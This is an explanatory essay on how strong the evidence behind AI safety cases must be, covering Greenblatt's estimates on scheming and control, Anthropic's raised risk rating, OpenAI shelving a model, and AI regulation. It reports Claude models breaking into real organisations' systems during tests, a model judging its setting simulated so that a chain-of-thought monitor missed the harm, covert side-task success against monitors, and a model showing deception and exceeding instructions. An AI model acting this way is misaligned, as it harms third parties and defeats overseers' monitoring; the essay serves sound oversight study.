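### How strong the evidence would have to be

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to make a convincing safety case for the most dangerous systems, those that outperform top human experts at virtually any task a person can do remotely. He had in mind a *high-assurance* safety case, which would show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25 percent. He gave companies a less than 20 percent chance of making this case if they built such AI within four years.

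One obstacle is security, because the company would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the weights. Another is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that every available kind of evidence would turn out well, including experiments on models with planted flaws and tests of behaviour. If it did, he said, his estimate of the probability that a model was scheming might fall to around 3 percent. The company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to lower that to 0.25 percent.

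An audit that safe models always pass would have that ratio if it caught 12 of every 13 schemers. If the initial chance of scheming were 20 percent instead of 3 percent, the required ratio would be about 100. To show with 95 percent confidence that an audit catches 12 of every 13, researchers would need to catch 38 planted schemers in a row and also show that real schemers are as easy to find as planted ones. The audit of sabotaging versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all three it was tested on.

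A company could instead argue for *control*, meaning that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a company could not reduce the risk tenfold this way without becoming uncompetitive, and about a 25 percent chance for a fourfold reduction. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and he expected estimates of scheming to depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because when the acceptable risk is very low, even evidence that is strong by the standards of current research falls far short of what is needed.

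Greenblatt also worried about researchers building tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but change nobody's actions if they were bad. He preferred work that could produce clear evidence of danger or help developers choose between safety methods.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to paper safety. Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and a safety case, as engineers in other industries understand it, is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument gives reviewers something to challenge, so they can find gaps they would miss in a list of test results. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false confidence, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe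 they do.

These replies give good reasons to write the argument down, but they don't show where a likelihood ratio of 13 would come from. Greenblatt himself thinks it is more achievable to make a case that the risk is below 5 percent. He also thinks that if a company is likely to proceed whatever the result, it would often do better to call the exercise "risk analysis".

### A risk rating that went up

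When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". (Anthropic first wrote "low" in the summary by mistake and corrected it later that month.) In a risk report published on 14 August, it raised the rating to "low".

The reason was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions.

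The August report rests its rating on a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that known misalignment can be expected to do little harm. Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but raised the rating because the incidents had made the company less certain. This seems right, because several of the claims depend on the company's tests, and the incidents showed that serious misbehaviour could escape those tests, without necessarily disproving any particular claim.

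Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but finds the argument behind it weaker than Anthropic does. The company lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or sabotaging safety research, and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that addressing these eight dangers is strong evidence only if they serve as a held-out test, meaning they were chosen without considering how to handle them. Otherwise, addressing them provides little evidence about dangers that nobody listed. He also notes that Anthropic did not notice the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

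Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller investigation, which said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. But Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. As with the models trained on poisoned fish recipes, the tests had left out the conditions that triggered the fault.

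The investigation also tested measures against a known failure, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact would have missed the worst case, the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic could still have said truthfully that it monitors its models' reasoning.

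Two newer models misbehaved in the simulation about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The company has added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. Training on similar scenarios might make future models safer, but it would also make those tests less informative about them.

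For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" despite signs that the model was better at acting covertly. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task undetected, the model succeeded 22 percent of the time without written reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15 percent in both settings, but against an older monitor. Anthropic argues that the stronger monitor partly offsets the new model's greater skill. Readers can check this claim because the company measured the monitor's performance rather than only announcing the upgrade. The stronger monitor roughly offset the model's greater skill when the model used written reasoning, but without written reasoning, more side tasks went undetected than before.

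In the same August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low for a stronger internal model, but was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test cannot distinguish between recent models if they all get nearly full marks, even if it worked well two years earlier.

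### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, poor test results stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was worse than earlier models in both respects.

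OpenAI's safety measures for this model might have looked much the same on paper as those for its predecessor, but the tests revealed a difference between the models. The decision also shows that a model OpenAI wants to sell can fail the company's tests, and that failing can have consequences. This makes it less likely that passing is a formality. It does not show how many unsafe models the tests would miss, and a successor trained against these particular failures could pass either because it is safer or because it has only learned to pass the tests.

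Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. When the same company trains the model, runs the tests and sets the pass mark, outsiders have to trust it not to lower the mark when a delay would cost more.

### What the rules ask for

Rules for AI developers mostly cover the measures developers take, although some also require them to justify the result. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no maximum level of risk, so developers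 don't have to prove that their models are below one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring proof that safety measures work. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to give regulators a report for each model explaining why its risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report is much like a safety case, with objectives, arguments and a scope. But each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and regulators have to judge whether the explanation is sound.

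Companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and its deadlines came later. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Forming a team and hiring an auditor are measures, and their value as evidence will depend on whether the auditors examine how the models behave or only whether the companies followed their own procedures.

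Companies have written documents to show how they comply. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the Californian law and the EU code, sets out its procedures for assessing and reducing risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes the company's practices. It warns that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework. Someone who hears that a model complies with a framework therefore needs to know which framework, and why complying with it would make the model safe enough.

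### Why process requirements are still useful

A law that allowed only models whose developers had proved them safe would be hard to apply, because no known method can provide such proof for a general-purpose model. Regulators would have to refuse every release or accept weak arguments as proof. They can, however, use records and witnesses to establish whether a company ran a test before release, reported an incident on time or gave an auditor the access it had promised. A company that lied about these things could face penalties.

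Some facts about how a model was developed also determine how to interpret evidence about the finished model. Testers cannot tell from the model alone how many versions the developer tried or which tests influenced training. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Disclosing them made its evidence easier to interpret, although it also made the company's record look worse. One was the error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to graders. It affects how far anyone can rely on the model's chain of thought, but an outside tester with access only to the model would have had little chance of discovering it.

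Facts about training can also support a safety claim more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its expectations about misalignment partly on training incentives and experience with earlier models. A model is somewhat less likely to have developed a kind of deception that training never rewarded. Researchers can sometimes test such an argument. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training records for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found examples, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training did not directly reward them. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This second result is product evidence, which the company could obtain only because it controlled the training.

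Process requirements are most useful when they make developers report facts that help a reader judge how much evidence a passed test provides. Nearly every developer will say yes if asked only whether it tested its model. A rule could instead require the developer to list the tests that influenced training, report how many versions it compared, and state each pass mark before running the test. An auditor could check all of these.

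The auditor would need to see more than the company's summary. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the set containing the fourth incident, which its first search had missed.
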